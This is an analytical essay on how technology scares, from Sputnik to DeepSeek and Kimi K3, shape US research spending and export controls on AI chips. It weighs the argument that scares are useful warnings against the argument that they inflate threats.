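# How technology scares shape US policy on AI and export controls

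## What a technology scare is and how Washington can respond

A technology scare is a burst of alarm, justified or not, among officials and the public after a sudden sign of a rival's technical progress. The United States has gone through several since October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite, Sputnik 1. After these scares, Washington founded a space agency, funded research programs and, since 2018, has written a growing set of rules on which computer chips China may obtain with the help of American technology.

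One recent scare first appeared in share prices. On Monday 27 January 2025, investors sold technology stocks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released artificial intelligence (AI) models that performed well and had apparently cost little to train. Nvidia, the American company whose chips power much of the AI industry, fell nearly 17 percent that day and lost about $589 billion in market value, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* reported. The Nasdaq index fell 3.1 percent. Nusca (2025), in *DeepSeek what it means for tech stocks AI startups*, called Nvidia's loss the largest one-day loss for any company in US history.

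A share price is a guess about one company's future profits, so the sell-off was a poor gauge of whether national power had shifted. Huw Roberts gave two reasons for the selling in *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* (2025), a commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute. DeepSeek's efficiency suggested that a competitive model needs less computing power than the market had assumed, and American AI companies faced stiffer Chinese competition than investors had expected. Only the competition bears directly on the balance between the two countries. Cheaper training may hurt Nvidia but help everyone who buys its chips, including American laboratories. DeepSeek's V3 model cost $5.6 million to train, against an estimated $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the smaller sum left out hardware, staff and experiments.

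### When alarm and information come apart

A strategic shock is an event that gives good reason to revise estimates of relative national power, and policy along with them. Unlike a scare, which is defined by mood and which anyone can observe in headlines, hearings and share prices, a shock is defined by evidence. Establishing one requires explaining what informed people believed before the event and why they should believe something else after it.

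A scare can therefore come without a shock. Roberts thought DeepSeek was such a case, at least geopolitically. The company had trained its models on Nvidia chips bought before the US restricted them in October 2023, so its success was weak evidence that the restrictions had failed. Western companies already knew many of its techniques, and DeepSeek's founder had named access to chips as the company's biggest difficulty. Roberts made this judgment within days of the event, and it could prove mistaken, but it is the right sort of argument because it is based on what the models revealed rather than on the excitement about them.

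Important developments can also cause little alarm. Roberts sketched a future in which Chinese companies spread cheap AI through factories, cities and offices faster than American ones do. The gains would compound, and American policymakers would realize only slowly that they had chosen the wrong path. Nobody would panic, because no single event would reveal the problem. In an actual case, reports that Chinese firms were using restricted American chips through data centers in Southeast Asia caused little stir. Such reports about DeepSeek and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, circulated well before the summer of 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, an analysis prepared for members of Congress, the Trump administration appears to have waited to respond until a Chinese firm had already made a major breakthrough this way.

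"Sputnik moment" is a political label for an event that the speaker thinks demands a national response like that of 1957–58. People who use it often mean that a rival has pulled ahead, and Roberts defined it as US capabilities being surpassed. But applying the label to an event does not show that this has happened, and the claim needs its own evidence.

An overreaction is a response that costs more than the knowledge available at the time could justify. A government that arms against a threat that later proves imaginary has not overreacted if its best evidence pointed to the threat. It has overreacted if it ignored better evidence in its own files, even if the program it bought turned out to be useful.

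### Four kinds of response

Washington can respond to a technology scare by spending money at home. Congress created NASA in 1958, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided roughly $52 billion for domestic chip factories and research. Such spending is meant to help the United States advance faster, but it does nothing to slow a rival and takes years to show results.

Export controls instead target the rival, by requiring a government license to send listed goods, software or technology to certain countries or users. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) recounts how Britain banned exports of textile machinery in the eighteenth century and how prominent Americans, encouraged by Alexander Hamilton, tried to get around the bans. It also describes the standing objection to such controls, which is that if a buyer can get a comparable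 product elsewhere, the control fails and the home company loses the sale. Since 1969 Congress has required the government to take this foreign availability into account.

Washington limits foreign products at home out of a somewhat different fear, that of dependence or espionage. In August 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying telecommunications equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A 2019 presidential order let the Commerce Department block private purchases of communications technology from foreign adversaries on security grounds.

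The government can also wait, whether out of neglect or as part of a bargain. In *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security postponed a rule that would have extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they own by half or more. The Congressional Research Service reports that China agreed in return to suspend its own new export control regime for a year.

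### Chips, open weights and distillation

AI models learn by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until their outputs improve. Training a model this way and running it for users both take enormous processing power, usually called compute. Most compute comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once, working with fast memory. Developers have relied on scaling laws, which say that models get better as their size, training data and compute grow. If that pattern continues, a country short of advanced chips will train fewer and weaker models, and a government that controls the chips can influence who develops advanced AI. That influence weakens when developers learn to do more with less compute, which is one reason DeepSeek's efficiency unsettled people in Washington as well as on Wall Street.

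Some developers keep their models' weights secret and sell access, while others publish the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, and the publisher cannot recall it. A rival's open release can therefore also help American companies, which can study the model and build on it. Export controls can do little to restrict such models. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the Commerce Department announced controls on the weights of the most advanced models but exempted every model whose weights were already widely available.

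Distillation means training a model to imitate a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the replies. This takes some compute but doesn't require the stronger model's secret weights. American AI companies and senior officials have accused Chinese firms of doing this on a large scale without permission. Distillation makes a scare harder to interpret because an impressive Chinese model might come from better methods, from chips that got past export controls, or from an American model's answers, and each explanation calls for a different policy.

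### How an export control works

A company that wants to sell an AI chip to a customer in China first checks the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces most export controls, maintains the list. Each entry has a classification number, a description and a reason for control. The descriptions of chips include performance thresholds, which give companies an incentive to design chips that fall just below them. After BIS restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips in October 2022, Nvidia cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and offered the modified versions to China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek used the H800. BIS restricted both modified chips a year after the first restrictions.

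Whether the seller needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the use. Even an unlisted product may need one, for example if it is going to a military user. Under the procedures Fergusson and colleagues describe, the seller applies to BIS, which has nine days to decide, ask for more information or refer the case to other departments. State, Defense and Energy then have 30 days to make a recommendation, and a department that doesn't reply is treated as consenting. Disputes go to a committee of officials, then to one of assistant secretaries, then to a board of cabinet secretaries and finally to the president. The president has no deadline. All the earlier stages together must finish within 90 days, though requests for information can pause the count.

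The officials judge each application against a license review policy. Under a presumption of denial, they start out expecting to refuse, while case-by-case review leaves the outcome open. Changing this policy can matter as much as changing the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the license requirement for chips like Nvidia's H200 but moved exports to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The change applies to chips below set limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth. The seller must show that American customers will not face delays and that shipments to China will not exceed half of those to US customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year because companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance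 of approval. Even a presumption of denial allows some individual approvals, as BIS made clear in 2023.

BIS also restricts exports by buyer, through the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that US officials consider a risk to national security or foreign policy. A committee from several departments, chaired by Commerce, decides on the entries. According to BIS guidance, a seller needs a license whenever a listed organization takes part in the deal, even as a shipping agent, and the most common review policy is a presumption of denial. Companies can reorganize, which weakens a list of names. Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, and BIS never listed the new owner's company, so Honor could resume business with American suppliers.

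Export controls would have little effect if they stopped at the US border, because factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's most advanced chips. Two rules extend the controls abroad, and one is based on a product's American content. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a foreign-made product generally falls under US control if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of its value, or more than 10 percent for a few countries such as Cuba and Iran. The threshold is zero for some chipmaking equipment.

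The other device, the foreign direct product rule, depends on how a factory made the product. It can cover a chip with no American parts if the maker used specified American technology or software, or if the plant or a major piece of its equipment is a product of such technology. In 2020 BIS used this rule to cover chips that firms anywhere made for Huawei with American tools, and it later extended the rule to advanced computing chips in general. *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* points out that every high-end chip has some connection to the United States, so the rule's reach is very wide.

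A Chinese company that rents time on chips in Malaysia does not import them, and until November 2026 the rules did not clearly require a license for such rentals.

### Who can act alone

The Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, and Congress has delegated much of it to the executive. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 grants the president broad authority over goods with both civilian and military uses and, unlike earlier statutes, never expires. It also frees the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and wait for comments. The H200 rule took effect the day it was published. In November 2026, a rule on remote access to chips took effect three days after it was publicly filed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS does not always write its own rules. Its announcement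 of the remote access rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

The president can overrule BIS, as Donald Trump did in 2025 after the bureau refused Nvidia a license to sell its H20 chip in China. Presidents can also use emergency powers. They used them to keep export controls in force for most of the years from 1994 to 2018, after Congress let the underlying statute lapse. Under trade law, they can also put tariffs on imports they find harmful to national security.

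Congress has to act when a response needs new money, a permanent agency like NASA, or a rule that the next administration cannot easily withdraw. Legislation takes longer than executive action. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access to chips under export controls. The bill had still not become law ten months later, when BIS addressed much the same problem by rule. This difference in speed favors export controls, which are often the strongest measure available in the weeks after a scare, whether or not they suit the problem. The executive can also withdraw them as quickly as it imposed them.

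### The main episodes

The right-hand column gives an early federal step that came after each trigger, though the trigger may not have caused it. The Congressional Research Service is the source for the steps since 2023.

| Date | Trigger | First notable response |
|---|---|---|
| October 1957 | Soviet launch of Sputnik 1 | White House science adviser, November 1957; NASA, 1958 |
| 1957–1961 | Forecasts of a Soviet lead in long-range missiles (the "missile gap") | Extra money for missiles, 1958 |
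| 1981–1982 | Japan's Fifth Generation computer project | Pentagon's Strategic Computing program, 1983 |
| 1985–1986 | Retreat of most US firms from memory chips under Japanese competition | US–Japan chip trade agreement, 1986 |
| 2018 | Huawei's advance in 5G mobile networks | Ban on federal purchases of Huawei equipment, August 2018 |
| August 2023 | Huawei phone with an advanced chip made in China | Wider chip controls, October 2023 |
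| January 2025 | DeepSeek's low-cost models and the fall in Nvidia's shares | 42 Chinese additions to the Entity List, March 2025 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot | White House accusation over restricted chips in Thailand, July 2026 |
| October 2026 | Report of alleged chip diversion to China through Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company | BIS rule on remote access to chips, November 2026 |

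Three questions apply to each row. The first is whether the event caused the policy or gave officials a chance to adopt one they had already prepared. Drafts and budgets from before the event are the best evidence. The second is whether the feared capability gap, the distance between the two countries' best systems, was real. Later counts of the Soviet arsenal answered this for missiles. For AI, analysts usually express the gap as months of lag and disagree about how to measure it. The third is whether the response achieved what officials wanted, and whether its drawbacks were justified given what was known at the time. A response can produce a useful agency even if the gap was imaginary, or fail to address a real gap because the rival soon learns to evade a new control.

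## The case that scares supply a needed warning

People who think technology scares do good argue that a democracy spends too little on research and security in calm years. The Aspen Institute made this point in *An Innovation Challenge for the United States* (2019), writing that even during the twentieth century's boom in innovation, "we needed a wakeup call: the Sputnik moment."

The argument is partly economic. Economists call research a public good because a company that pays for basic research can't stop others from using what it finds. Companies therefore fund less research than the country would want. Security has the same problem, since an army protects everyone inside the border whether or not they paid for it. Governments can make up the shortfall, but the benefits come years after the spending, often after the politicians who voted for it have left office. The people who lose from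 a new program, such as an agency with a competing project, feel the loss at once and have many chances to block it in Washington. A rival's visible success makes the harm from delay easy to picture and makes it embarrassing to block the program. On this view, the reasons for the policy existed before the scare, which gets people to act on them.

Margonelli (2025), writing in *Issues in Science and Technology*, gives an example of how science is neglected in calm years. By the mid-1950s, Washington's postwar enthusiasm for science had faded so much that the secretary of defense joked that "basic research is when you don't know what you're doing." But Margonelli also offers a less flattering explanation for why support returns. Politicians have turned to science when a rival worried them and they had few other positive policies to offer, and research money can go to their own districts. Research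 is therefore a popular response to a scare whether or not it is needed.

Ron Lehman makes the fullest case that a sudden shock can spur needed action in *"Sputnik-like" Events* (2016), a chapter for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. He contrasts such events with the proverbial frog in a slowly heated pot, which doesn't jump out because no single moment seems bad enough. He writes that overworked officials tend to dismiss a possible weapon as improbable until somebody demonstrates it. A sudden threat may then produce "opportunities, resources, and the will to act" that were missing before. He also reports the argument that America's early embarrassments in space, including a rocket that blew up on the launch pad in December 1957, led to a larger and better response than a quick success would have.

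Lehman also thinks that a country avoids gradual decline only through talent, money and programs sustained over many years, but a scare may last only months. If voters and politicians are as impatient as the argument assumes, they should grow impatient again long before the research pays off. So a scare has to produce something that outlasts it, such as an agency, a statute or a generation of trained engineers.

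Supporters of this view usually answer by pointing to history. According to an opinion piece in the Gulf Times, Americans feared losing their edge to the Soviet Union and then to Japan, invested each time and came out stronger. An essay in American Affairs goes further and suggests that the US might have lost the Cold War if it had chosen different policies after Sputnik. NDU Press (2021) published the related claim that American leaders let their innovation system "languish and shrink" in the calm after they had won. This history fits the view, but it fits equally well with the fears having been exaggerated, because a country that was ahead all along would also have come out ahead. American history alone can't settle the matter, which is a good reason to compare countries.

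### Creative insecurity

The political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor made that comparison in *The Politics of Innovation* (2016). He rejected the usual explanation for why some countries are better than others at science and technology, which is that they have better domestic institutions, such as patent law, research subsidies or free markets. In a later talk, *Why Are Some Countries Better at Science & Technology Than Others?* (2018), he listed twenty strong and durable democracies that had not become top innovators, including Australia, Italy and Norway.

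Taylor's explanation is political. New technology creates winners and losers, and "the losers resort to politics to slow innovation", as he said in a feature that Georgia Tech excerpted. Foreign threats encourage innovation because a threatened country needs its own weapons, or exports to pay for strategic imports, and can less easily protect the losers. Taylor uses the term "creative insecurity" for the condition in which people perceive more danger from foreign military or economic competition than from political and economic rivals at home. A country facing serious foreign threats may therefore still stagnate if its people see domestic rivals as the greater danger.

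If Taylor is right, innovation should rise as external threats come to outweigh domestic tensions, whatever a country's institutions. He measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cite. Between 1975 and 1995, countries that had been through more serious military confrontations tended to have higher innovation rates. He also placed more than thirty countries on a five-point scale, from mostly domestic to mostly external threat, and compared their positions with their innovation rates from 1970 to 2010. He counted frequent strikes, high inequality and a recent civil war among the signs that domestic tensions dominate, and heavy dependence on imported food and energy as a sign that external threats do.

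Taylor's case studies cover Israel and Taiwan, which innovated rapidly, Ireland and Mexico, which did less well, and the early American republic. He presents them as checks on whether the theory is plausible rather than as definitive tests, according to a 2017 review of *The Politics of Innovation*. The reviewer, though an admirer, raised two problems. Historians may disagree about how threatened a country felt at a given time, and an imminent attack would divert resources from laboratories to immediate defense. Taylor's own work also offers a rival explanation. In *Innovation and Alliances*, he and his co-authors found that security ties with the United States are associated with more innovation, according to a Georgia Tech summary. Israel and Taiwan had both enemies and American backing, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

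Even if the theory is correct, it supports the case for technology scares only if a scare changes what people fear most and the change lasts for years. Israelis and Taiwanese have lived with danger for decades, while a scare over a satellite or an AI model may fade within months. The theory is also about how much a country innovates, so it is no basis for judging whether Washington chose the right response to a particular event. People who welcome scares in effect assume that a society can have the urgency without the threat of military catastrophe. Taylor himself has asked whether it can, in a column that Today in the Markets reposted.

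### A warning without an event

In 2005 a committee of American scientists, university presidents and executives tried to raise the alarm when nothing in particular had happened. Senators Lamar Alexander and Jeff Bingaman had asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, what Congress should do to keep the country competitive. The committee finished *Rising Above The Gathering Storm* (2005) ten weeks after its first meeting. Its members feared "the abruptness with which a lead in science and technology can be lost" and doubted that the country could easily regain one. They expected the trouble to appear gradually, as it does for Lehman's frog, over a surprisingly short period and without a sudden "wakeup" call.

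The committee made four recommendations, on schools, research, universities and economic policy, and divided them into twenty actions. The first action was to recruit 10,000 science and mathematics teachers a year by offering four-year scholarships worth up to $20,000 annually in return for five years of teaching in public schools. *Recommendations from New National Academies Report* (2005), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics, reports the committee's rough cost estimate for the whole package as about $9 billion to more than $20 billion a year. The members called this modest compared with the likely return, though they admitted that the available information was only partly adequate.

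Physics Today reported that when Norman Augustine, the committee's chairman, presented the findings to the House science committee that October, he knew he wasn't telling its members anything new. The National Summit on Competitiveness placed the report in a series of similar warnings, including those from the Council on Competitiveness in December 2004 and the Business Roundtable in July 2005. Congress responded with the America COMPETES Act of 2007. According to the Congressional Research Service's *America COMPETES Act*, the law authorized funding increases for the National Science Foundation, the laboratories of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Energy Department's Office of Science. An authorization permits spending, but Congress still has to vote the money separately.

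So Congress can adopt a large research program without a shock like Sputnik, which counts against the idea that only a scare will move it. A defender of that idea could reply that the quiet warning won permission to spend, but a scare would have won the money itself. In 2010, members of the same committee welcomed the act but judged that the country's competitive position faced greater challenges than before, according to MRS Bulletin's *Further investments in S&T vital to U.S. economic competitiveness* (2010). Perhaps a warning without an alarming event is too weak, but committees of scientists usually call for more research money, so the members' judgment is limited evidence of that.

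### Borrowing the name of Sputnik

President Barack Obama tried to create the missing urgency by comparing the present to 1957, although no new launch by a rival had prompted him. "This is our generation's Sputnik moment," he told Congress in January 2011, in a passage that the White House (2011) released in advance. His account of 1957 fit the view that scares supply a needed warning. After the Soviets got into space first, he said, the United States invested in research and education, reached the moon, and gained new industries and millions of jobs. AIP recorded his promise of a budget that would help bring research back to a level unseen since the height of the space race, with money for biomedicine, information technology and especially clean energy. Kennamer reported in *Obama believes America is facing its 'Sputnik moment'* that the same speech proposed a five-year freeze on most other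 domestic spending. The comparison thus helped Obama argue for an exception for research while he was asking a Republican House to agree to cuts.

China was harder to dramatize as a rival than the Soviet Union. American companies had moved manufacturing and technology there over many years, so there was no single day when people could notice the shift. *Will America Squander Its New Sputnik Moment?*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, says Americans followed every launch of the early space race, while many now "remain ignorant of just how far behind their country has fallen."

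The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, "AI's Sputnik moment." *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a Hoover Institution paper by Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), makes the best argument for treating the release as a useful warning. It calls DeepSeek a strategic shock because people in American policy circles had assumed that China could not build advanced, globally competitive AI at scale. Roberts, by contrast, had judged the same event a scare without a shock. The two judgments are partly compatible, because an event can correct a careless belief in Washington without changing what specialists should think. But Langan Riekhof and Lin also make the need for a major response part of their definition, and they concede that calling a surprise strategic is therefore "somewhat discretionary". That is a serious weakness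 if the label is then used to justify the response.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which set off another scare. David Sacks, an investor and adviser to President Trump, said "This is how you lose the AI race" and blamed American regulation, according to ANI's *Moonshot AI Launches Kimi K3 Model, Rivals US AI* (2026). A commentary on ChinaTechNews, *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026), used the Sputnik comparison to argue against a crackdown on Chinese open-weight models. Sacks wanted fewer rules, just as Obama had wanted clean energy in an earlier scare. A scare may alert people to a problem, but they seem to choose the remedy themselves, often one they already favored.

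### A false alarm and a missed one

Much of this case rests on the argument that the risks are unequal. Responding to a false alarm wastes some money, but ignoring a true one may cause the country to lose its lead for good. The *Gathering Storm* committee argued this way when it warned that a lost lead might never be regained and called the costs of acting modest.

Suppose a response to a warning costs C, the warning has a probability p of being right, and if it is right the response prevents a share e of a loss L. Acting is worthwhile when p × e × L is greater than C. The committee's $20 billion a year for ten years makes C $200 billion. Suppose, purely for illustration, that losing the lead would cost $10 trillion and that the response would prevent half of that loss. Then the government should act if the warning has more than a 4 percent chance of being right, which would mean acting on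 many warnings that turn out to be false.

Nobody knows L, and a large enough guess will justify almost any expense. The calculation also omits the rival's reaction. If the response provokes the rival into steps that cost the United States a further $2 trillion, the warning needs a 44 percent chance of being right to justify the response. The argument therefore assumes that false alarms cost little and that the rival won't be provoked.

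That is a fair assumption for research and teaching. Better-trained teachers are useful even if the rival was never ahead, provided the money earns a decent return, and they threaten nobody. The assumption is harder to defend for weapons. Lehman counts 5,543 American nuclear warheads in 1957 and 31,255 ten years later, and he names the Soviet successes in space among the influences on that buildup. In his account, Soviet officials said little at first about their achievements, but the excitement of Western audiences prompted them to stage one spectacular after another. Their growing confidence perhaps made the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis more likely. If so, the harm came partly from the public panic, before any American program had produced results.

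Export controls raise the problem in a different form because they are meant to hurt a rival. Chinese leaders see American controls as an external threat, and by Taylor's reasoning such a threat should make China innovate more. The theory that best supports scares at home is therefore also a reason to worry about their effects abroad. PRS Group's *Does Geopolitical Risk Shape Innovation?* summarizes economic research with a similar finding, that greater political risk in supplier countries leads to more domestic innovation and less reliance on those suppliers. A false alarm could therefore do lasting harm if it leads China to learn to do without American chips.

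Aum and Wang (2024) suggest in *Insecurity and Ambition* that ambition drives China's effort as well as fear. They tested a version of Taylor's theory on China, using its innovation policies and its research spending as a share of the economy. They found some support for the theory, but China had also raised its research effort when external threats were falling and the country was stable at home. One example of ambition, in Georgia Tech's *What Drives China's Innovation Efforts in the Science and Technology Fields?*, is a 2010 program aimed at emerging industries where China would face no established companies. American restraint would probably not have kept China out of advanced technology. The harm from provoking China is whatever the controls add to an effort already under way, which is much harder to measure than a budget.

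Bans on foreign products can also hurt research and diplomacy. According to the ChinaTechNews commentary, barring Chinese models from the United States would put American researchers at a disadvantage, since everyone else could still use the models, and would undo progress in AI safety talks with Beijing.

### What would count against the view

One way to test the view that scares supply a needed warning is to compare the spending that follows a scare with lists of needs written before it. If the view is right, the money should go mostly to things that informed people had already asked for, as the *Gathering Storm* committee did with its twenty actions. If it goes instead to whatever resembles the rival's achievement, the scare has distorted policy. Another test is to check research budgets a decade later. The argument depends on benefits that arrive late, and funding that rises and falls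 with the alarm will rarely last long enough to produce them.

Evidence that governments regularly make such investments without a scare would also weaken this view. The America COMPETES Act is a partial example. If there were several fuller ones, scares would explain little about why governments make these investments.

A critic writing for RealClearMarkets (2026) observes that essays on America's lost edge keep returning to the same themes of a rival better at military innovation, failing schools and the need for an industrial policy. This habit makes it hard to test the view that scares supply a needed warning, because anyone who draws these conclusions from a true alarm, a false alarm and no alarm alike isn't learning from the event. To show that scares work as warnings, their defenders would have to name some that Washington was right to ignore.

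## The case that scares exaggerate threats

Critics of technology scares can easily name alarms that Washington should have ignored. They argue that American politics exaggerates foreign dangers, and that people easily overstate a rival's new satellite or AI model because few can judge how important it is.

Political scientists call this threat inflation, which *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear* (Thrall and Cramer, 2009) defines as an effort by elites to create more concern about a threat than disinterested analysis would justify. It compares four competing explanations. Realists point out that a government has reason to assume the worst because it can never be sure what a rival intends. Other scholars look to domestic politics, where some groups benefit from fear; to psychology, since sudden and vivid events strongly affect how people judge danger; or to a society's shared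 ideas about who its enemies are. Only the explanation from domestic politics requires anyone to mislead the public, and in the other three people can exaggerate a danger sincerely.

### How officials sold a war

*Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann, 2004) examines how President George W. Bush's administration won support for invading Iraq in 2003. The case involved a war, not a technology race, but the administration's argument depended on claims about weapons programs that voters couldn't inspect. The paper lists four signs that distinguish threat inflation from ordinary caution: claims that disinterested experts would find implausible, worst-case answers to many unrelated questions at once, double standards for evidence, and circular reasoning. In an example of the last, officials cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons,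 and the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

Officials could exaggerate the threat from Iraq partly because they controlled the intelligence. Shortly before Congress voted in October 2002 to authorize force, the administration released part of an intelligence estimate and kept forty caveats and dissents secret. In one of them, State Department analysts concluded that the aluminum tubes Iraq had sought were not meant for nuclear weapons. The administration declassified the dissents in July 2003, after the invasion.

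The press did little to correct the exaggerated claims about Iraq. Kaufmann cites a count of 393 sources on network television news over two weeks in early 2003. More than half were US officials, and only 4 percent were Americans expressing doubt. Reporters may have feared losing access to officials, and they had few prominent opponents to quote. Leading Democrats worried about looking weak and preferred to criticize Bush from the hawkish side. A president's opponents can also start a scare by taking the more hawkish position, as Democrats did over the supposed missile gap.

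One mechanism Kaufmann describes is changing the question under debate. Before 2002, most experts agreed that the United States could contain Iraq within its region. Bush's officials didn't try very hard to refute them, and instead raised the question of whether Hussein would attack Americans directly, on which few people had settled views. Support for an invasion rose from about 50 percent in August 2002 to 66 percent the following March. Similarly, a dispute over whether a technology safety rule is worth its cost can become a dispute over losing to China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives the example of Senator Ted Cruz, who announced a hearing by saying that America would beat China through innovation, not by burdening developers with European-style rules.

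Scholars disagree about what made the Iraq campaign work. *Militarized Patriotism* (2007) rejects both presidential power and fear after the September 11 attacks as the main explanation. Kaufmann admits that one case can't establish a pattern. But in *From the "Red Juggernaut" to Iraqi WMD*, Cavanaugh (2007) also found threat inflation in early estimates of the Soviet threat and in the escalation in Vietnam.

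Iraq is also an awkward comparison for technology scares. Bush wanted the public alarmed, whereas Eisenhower tried to calm the country after Sputnik. No White House can monopolize the facts about an open-weight model, because outsiders can test it themselves. Kaufmann's worry about secret evidence applies better to questions that testing can't answer, such as which chips a Chinese company used and how it got them.

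### Who gains from alarm

A Cato Institute chapter on threat inflation explains the problem through interest groups. A feared enemy brings large benefits to the agencies and contractors that deal with it, while the cost is spread so thinly over taxpayers that few organize against it. The chapter uses this kind of reasoning to explain why fears tend to outlast the dangers that caused them and why reactions to new threats are often slow. The slow reactions complicate the case against scares, because a new threat lacks the offices and budgets devoted to older ones, and a scare may be how it first gains a constituency.

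AI companies have gained from fear of China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Donald Trump's 2025 inauguration, telling him that America had to win "the AI War." Scale had received a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. According to the same article, OpenAI's Sam Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a vast project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks, and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch.

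A company that profits from a warning may still be right, and the article allows that some who give the warning are sincere. Critics of such warnings have backers too. Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for several of the policy groups in the story. It seems more telling that companies draw opposite policies from the same fear. Anthropic's chief executive wants tighter controls on chips so that China can't catch up, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. If the same fear can support whatever each company already wanted, it gives little reason to choose one policy over the other.

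### One feat and a whole economy

Even an honest observer can misjudge a rival by paying too much attention to the moment of invention. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that people who study the rise and fall of nations make this mistake. On the usual theory, a country rises by dominating the newest industries, so a rival's breakthrough is an early sign of its rise. Ding thinks this is wrong for general-purpose technologies, which are useful in almost every industry. Electricity is the standard example, and many people expect AI to be another.

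A factory gains little from adding an electric motor to a building laid out for steam unless it also rearranges the work. Thousands of firms have to make the same change, which takes decades, so the country that gains most is the one that spreads the technology most widely. To do that, it needs many competent engineers, schools that train them and common technical standards more than it needs a few brilliant laboratories.

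Ding's cases include the late nineteenth century, when the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Germany led the world in chemicals, so a British official who judged rivals by their new industries would have mistaken Germany for the main challenger. Ding traces American success to machine tools, which allowed factories to make interchangeable parts for goods as different as guns, sewing machines and bicycles. Americans didn't have the best science, but they trained many mechanical engineers and agreed on standards for things like screw threads, so the methods spread from one industry to the next.

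In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, an International Monetary Fund review of Ding's book, Wellisz (2024) recalls that American officials in the 1980s feared Japan because it dominated consumer electronics and semiconductors. Ding rejects that reasoning. In an interview with The Wire China, he argued that leaders are fixating on the wrong things in AI too, and that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies. Huw Roberts, writing for RUSI, worried that China might be better at it, but they agree that adoption is the right measure.

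Ding's theory is designed to explain economic power over decades, but a single feat can matter a great deal for military power. The rocket that launched Sputnik could also carry a warhead, no matter how badly Soviet factories ran.

### Talk of a race

Critics of AI policy also object to the word "race." Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of merely talking about one. They warned that developers could cut corners on safety and that conflict could become more likely.

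Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in 2025, in work that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes. He wrote that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke argued that Chinese policy aims to get AI adopted across the economy, and that the real race to AGI is between American companies. Transformer adds that China's main AI plan doesn't mention AGI and that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralize compute, which a serious state effort would require. This is decent evidence about government priorities, but public plans can leave things out, and the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI.

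Ó hÉigeartaigh fears that the fiction will come true. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) explain how this could happen. Washington takes a Chinese advance as a sign of hostile ambition and spends more. Beijing sees the spending, can't tell whether it is defensive, and responds. Washington then treats the response as proof that its first fear was correct. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, because each side's effort to protect itself makes the other feel less safe.

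A hypothetical example shows how a false alarm can produce evidence that seems to confirm it. Suppose a mistaken scare leads Washington to spend an extra $10 billion, and each government responds to every extra dollar the other spends by spending 60 cents more itself. Beijing adds $6 billion, Washington adds $3.6 billion in reply, and so on, until the total increase settles at about $15.6 billion for the United States and $9.4 billion for China. An analyst who looks only at the final figures will find a real Chinese buildup and may conclude that the scare was justified. If each side responded to every extra dollar with more than a dollar, spending would never settle.

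It is unclear how much American talk of an AI race actually pushes China to race. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained that America's AI Action Plan, which opens by describing a race for dominance, had made life harder for Chinese advocates of safety rules. But Americans have talked of an AI race since about 2017, and if China still isn't racing toward AGI, as these critics maintain, that talk has not yet provoked it to start. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes the more careful position that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing and that Washington should avoid provoking it.

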